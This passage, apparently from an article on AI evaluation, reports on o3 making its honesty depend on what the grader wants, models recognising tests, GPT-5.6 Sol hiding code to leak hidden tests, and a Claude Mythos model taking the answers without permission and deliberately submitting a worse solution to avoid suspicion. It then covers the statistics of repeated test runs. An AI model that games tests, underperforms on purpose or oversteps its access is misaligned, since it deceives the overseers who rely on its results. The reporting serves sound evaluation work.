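The rise during training was observed in a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in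 a new model might only mean that the documents had failed.

The study shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend much more on what it believes the grader wants. But the run focused on capabilities, so the study doesn't show how strong this effect is in training on human preferences. The versions tested also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training.

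### Why new questions may not help

The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. An honesty test that led it to the same prediction would have produced a good score, even if every question was new. New questions prevent a model from remembering answers, but it can still work out what the test rewards.

Suppose the shop's assistant invents a rule in 10% of its answers, except when it thinks a question is a test, in which case it never does. It recognises 90% of test questions and mistakes 5% of customers' questions for tests. Invented rules would then appear in 1% of test answers and 9.5% of answers to customers. New test questions in the same style would give the same 1%, and adding more of them would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate customers see.

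Models do reason about tests in this way. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined o3's written reasoning during the same kind of training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model recognized that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight also increased on tests of programming ability, even where the model's overall reasoning did not get longer.

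Later alignment training didn't reliably remove this reasoning. On an impossible programming task, its frequency fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of capabilities training and the released model. On the test with falsified reports, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Both drops on that test could reflect a real improvement, or the model could have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to determine which.

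Some models have also looked for the answers during a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Evaluators therefore have to keep the answers and grading programs on a system the model can't reach.

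In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). It is less clear how often this affects ordinary use. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed written reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns and 0.01% of internal conversations with its programming agent. These figures leave out any such reasoning the models didn't write down.

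Developers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by taking the questions from real conversations and keeping their spelling mistakes, missing details and irrelevant remarks. They can also compare test results with later outcomes. If the shop's test finds invented rules in 1% of answers, but a check of real conversations behind refused refunds suggests a much higher rate, the test understates the problem. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking throughout training, because reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities can introduce it as a side effect.

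### Acting on what a test reveals

Strict separation also has the drawback that developers can't use what they learn from the final test set to guide training. If the set shows that the assistant invents rules about gift cards, customers will keep hearing those rules until the developers act on the result. Rare failures are especially valuable to learn from because it takes so many questions to find them.

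The developers can use the result without training on the failed questions. They should first look for the cause. Perhaps the assistant's instructions leave out the terms for gift cards, or the annotators never saw a question about them. After fixing the cause, the developers can move the exposed questions into the tuning set and test the next version on new ones, written by people who haven't seen the old set.

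Developers should retire the whole set, not just the questions the assistant got wrong. Suppose the assistant answers 450 of 500 questions correctly, and the developers replace the 50 it missed with new ones. If the assistant hasn't changed and repeats its earlier answers, it will get all 450 old questions right and about 45 of the new ones, so its score will rise from 90% to about 99%.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar procedure at Anthropic. The team forms a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, tests it in experiments, and looks for a remedy that also improves results on a held-out test. It then applies the remedy to a large training run and watches for unexpected effects. For blackmail, the researchers concluded that the safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, which had not prepared the model to act on its own with tools. Test results improved faster when the training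 conversations included descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed to use them.

New test questions take time and money to produce, so developers should decide in advance how much each use of the final set will reveal. A pass or fail result reveals less than a score, which reveals much less than a list of failed questions. If the shop can collect 2,000 suitable questions, it could divide them into four final sets and open a new one for each major release.

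Even this cycle can favour the wrong kind of improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that when developers turn every failure they catch into a test and then optimise against it, they may select for models that misbehave only where nobody is checking. New tests should therefore differ from the old ones in form as well as wording, and some evidence should come from sources other than tests. The shop's returns desk provides such evidence every month, from conversations that began with ordinary customers' questions.

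## How many runs show that a system has improved?

Even a well-protected test gives a slightly different score each time, because the model samples new answers. Suppose the shop's developers retrain the assistant on feedback and test the old and new versions on 200 difficult questions. The old version gets 80% right and the new one gets 83%. The new version may be better, or it may have sampled more correct answers by chance, or those 200 questions may happen to suit it.

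Chance can easily change a system's score by a few percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents (models that use tools to work through a programming task) on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used three models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on each problem, for a total of 60,000 runs. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

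Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another.

### Variation between questions and between runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from all the questions that people might ask. Let $x_i$ be the chance that the assistant answers question $i$ correctly. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs on each, the standard error of the average score (its typical distance from the true value) is

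$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)}$$

The first term in the brackets is the variation between questions, some of which are harder than others. The second is the variation between runs on the same question. Adding runs per question shrinks only the second term, but adding questions shrinks both.

Two imaginary assistants show the difference. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, and the developers test them on 200 questions:

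| Assistant | Standard error with 1 run per question | With 10 runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

With one run per question, both assistants get about 180 answers right, and the developers can't tell them apart. Ten runs per question would distinguish them. But for the second assistant, the extra runs only repeat the first run's results, and the developers still don't know how many of their customers' other questions it gets wrong.

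Most systems fall between these extremes. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives a variance of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs. A developer who can afford 1,000 answers should then spread them over as many questions as possible:

| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
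| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 2.9 points |

The coding results have the same limit. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 31.4% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Every run used the same 500 problems, so that standard deviation does not include the variation between problems. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, and unlimited runs on those problems would reduce it only to about 1.8.

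Whether that remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the developers want to know. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more runs can measure performance on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as developers want, but can't do the same for tasks outside the set or correct a set that doesn't represent real use.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the shop's 200 questions are really 20 questions in ten wordings each, the answers within a group will tend to be right or wrong together. Miller recommends computing the standard error from whole groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. For the same reason, developers shouldn't treat ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000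 independent results.

Prompt wording can also make results vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the formula to cover differences between questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs. Developers can average over all three, but averaging within one test can't remove the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout it, such as the judge model or the temperature.

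Miller advises against testing at a temperature of zero to reduce noise unless the product will run at that temperature, because the setting changes the system under test. The coding agent that solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 solved only 20.4% at zero.

### Is 83% better than 80%?

Suppose first that the developers tested the two versions on separate sets of 200 questions, with one run per question. The standard errors are

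$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}} = 2.8 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.83\times0.17}{200}} = 2.7 \text{ points}$$

and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.8^2+2.7^2}$, or about 3.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 10.6. Two equally good versions would produce a gain of 3 points or more about 22% of the time. The result doesn't establish an improvement, although it doesn't rule one out either.

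The developers can do better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. A difficult question then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s_A, \bar s_B)$$

Here $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$ are the two average scores. The covariance is positive when the versions tend to find the same questions hard. In practice, the developers can count the questions on which the versions differ. All three rows below are compatible with scores of 80% and 83%:

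| Only the new version is right | Only the old version is right | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 questions | 27 questions | 3.9 points | −4.6 to +10.6 |
| 14 questions | 8 questions | 2.3 points | −1.6 to +7.6 |
| 6 questions | None | 1.2 points | +0.6 to +5.4 |

The first row shows what the developers would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated, in which case pairing gains nothing. In the last row, the new version corrected six errors and introduced none. If the retraining had made no difference, each of those six questions would have been equally likely to favour either version, and all six would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. So the same 3-point gain can be convincing or unconvincing depending on the individual answers, which published comparisons often leave out.

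### Choosing the number of questions and runs

Pairing cancels differences in difficulty, but not the luck of individual answers, because the two versions draw theirs independently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated these sources of noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that variation between runs was usually the larger one in paired comparisons. Averaging several runs is therefore particularly useful once the developers have paired the questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy would have to differ by this much for the result to count as statistically significant:

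| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one run | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

Repeated runs can help more when developers compare two versions of one model. Wang examined two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the choice of problems contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the sampling of answers.

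Miller gives a formula for planning such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developers need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

questions. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the versions, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their average variances between runs. With 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes should actually give slightly smaller figures, 12.9 and 6.8.)

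For the shop, suppose $\omega^2$ is 0.03 and the two run variances add up to 0.08, which is close to the middle row of the table with 14 and 8 questions. Detecting a 3-point gain would take:

| Runs per question for each version | Questions needed | Answers to check per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 960 | 960 |
| 5 | About 400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | About 330 | 3,300 |
| Unlimited | About 260 | – |

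Testing each version on a separate set of questions would require about 2,600 questions per version. If a program can check the answers, five runs on 400 questions may be the cheapest plan, because good questions are expensive to write. If staff have to check every answer, one run on 960 questions is better. A set of 200 questions would be too small regardless of the number of runs.

These calculations apply to a single comparison that the developers planned in advance. If they pick the best of many versions, they need fresh questions, as explained in the previous section.

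### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether a system fails occasionally on every task or constantly on a few. Two other measures do. If a system succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Evaluators average each measure over the tasks. The two imaginary assistants from earlier have the same average but very different results over eight runs:

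| Assistant | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 90% of runs on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, as a programmer can with automatic tests. The shop's customers can't do this because each sees only one answer. Both assistants will give the same number of customers a wrong answer, but the second one's mistakes are easier to find and fix because a single run on an affected question always reveals them. The first assistant can pass a test on a question and later give a customer the wrong answer to it.

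Estimating pass^k requires some care. Suppose the true success rate on a task is 50%, so pass^2 is 25%. An evaluator who runs it twice and squares the observed success rate will get 0, 25% or 100%, with an average of 37.5%. An unbiased method, which Bjarnason and colleagues use, takes all possible sets of $k$ runs and counts the share in which every run succeeded. With $c$ successes in $m$ runs, that is

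$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Pass^k can also hide changes in individual tasks. An update could make the assistant reliable on gift cards and unreliable on opened items without changing the overall figure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses paired tests over repeated runs to find which tasks improved and which got worse.

### No failures in 300 runs

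The usual formula for standard error doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives zero, as if the assistant could never be wrong.

Suppose staff check the assistant's answers to 300 different questions from ordinary customers and find no invented rules. If the true rate of invented rules is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

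If the failure rate were above 1%, the staff would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This is an example of the rule of three, by which the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, after $n$ independent runs without a failure. If a thousand customers a day ask about returns, ten of them could still be told about a rule that doesn't exist, even after a perfect result on 300 questions. Reducing that limit to one customer a day would take about 3,000 answers without a failure. The developer in the opening section who asked the same question ten times could rule out only failure rates above about 26% for that question.

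The 300 runs have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 questions aren't independent if the assistant tends to get a given question always right or always wrong. In the worst case they are equivalent to 30 observations, which raises the limit to about 10%. Three hundred runs on a single question give a limit of 1% for that question and almost no information about the others. The rule also holds only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as with customers.

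The same difficulty lets rare failures escape correction during training.

### How consistent are current systems?

Current agents often fail to repeat their own successes. The largest set of repeated runs on work like the shop's comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a hotel booking. Each agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and a program checks whether the right records changed and no others did. Each model attempted every task 20 times:

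| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks (48%) | 401 tasks (79%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks (25%) | 462 tasks (91%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks (46%) | 360 tasks (71%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks (13%) | 476 tasks (94%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 tasks (7%) | 453 tasks (89%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 5 passed every run on nearly twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the study, but it solved few of them reliably. For refunds that nobody reviews, the third column is more informative than the average.

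Some of this variation comes from outside the agents. The simulated customer is also a language model and can phrase its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors such as failed connections as failures, so an agent could miss a perfect record because of one lost connection.

Programming agents show similar gaps. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of problems on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger coding model, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, pass@3 scores are typically two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

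Other failures are persistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of task. Retrying does little to fix these errors, so developers have to find the cause.

### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

AI models became steadily more accurate over the two years to mid-2026, but their reliability improved more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks. A combined measure of reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The models became better at estimating their own chance of success, but the consistency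 of their results improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.

Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from 10% to 50% success on a task therefore drops from 0.64 to 0, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost nothing to 3%. Some of the slow progress in consistency may come from models that have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time. Customers would welcome that change, so pass^k is a better guide to whether a product has become more dependable.

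A newer model can be much more consistent than an older one but less accurate on average. Li and colleagues tested four successive OpenAI models, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 46% and passed 44 tasks in all 20 runs. The figures were 65% and 128 tasks for GPT-5.4, 62% and 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58% and 231 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also failed more consistently than GPT-5.4, with 147 tasks it never passed compared with 45. These results come from one benchmark with one group of settings.

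### Does feedback training make a system more consistent?

The narrowing of outputs described earlier suggests that training should make repeated runs more alike, in their mistakes as well as their correct answers. The closest direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and the results are mixed.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) followed one model through successive stages of training on grade-school mathematics. When reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it stopped solving some that it had solved only occasionally. Losing such problems hardly affects pass@1, which is an average over runs, but it can lower pass@32 considerably. A problem that the model solves in 5% of runs has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@32 of 81%. When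 the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained model, both measures rose.

*KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search documents and answer questions, also found gains at every number of attempts. After three rounds of training, a single attempt did as well as the best of eight attempts by the original model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce variety when it improves consistency.

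Neither study used human feedback. Comparing a company's base model with its finished version doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared such pairs from Meta and notes that the finished versions also went through instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes. Meta did not release the intermediate versions, so the researchers could attribute the differences only to the combination of feedback and these other changes.

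To isolate the effect of the human judgements, researchers could train copies of one model with and without them, keep everything else the same, and run each copy many times on the same tasks. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because even a precisely measured difference between two copies could be due to chance in a single training run.
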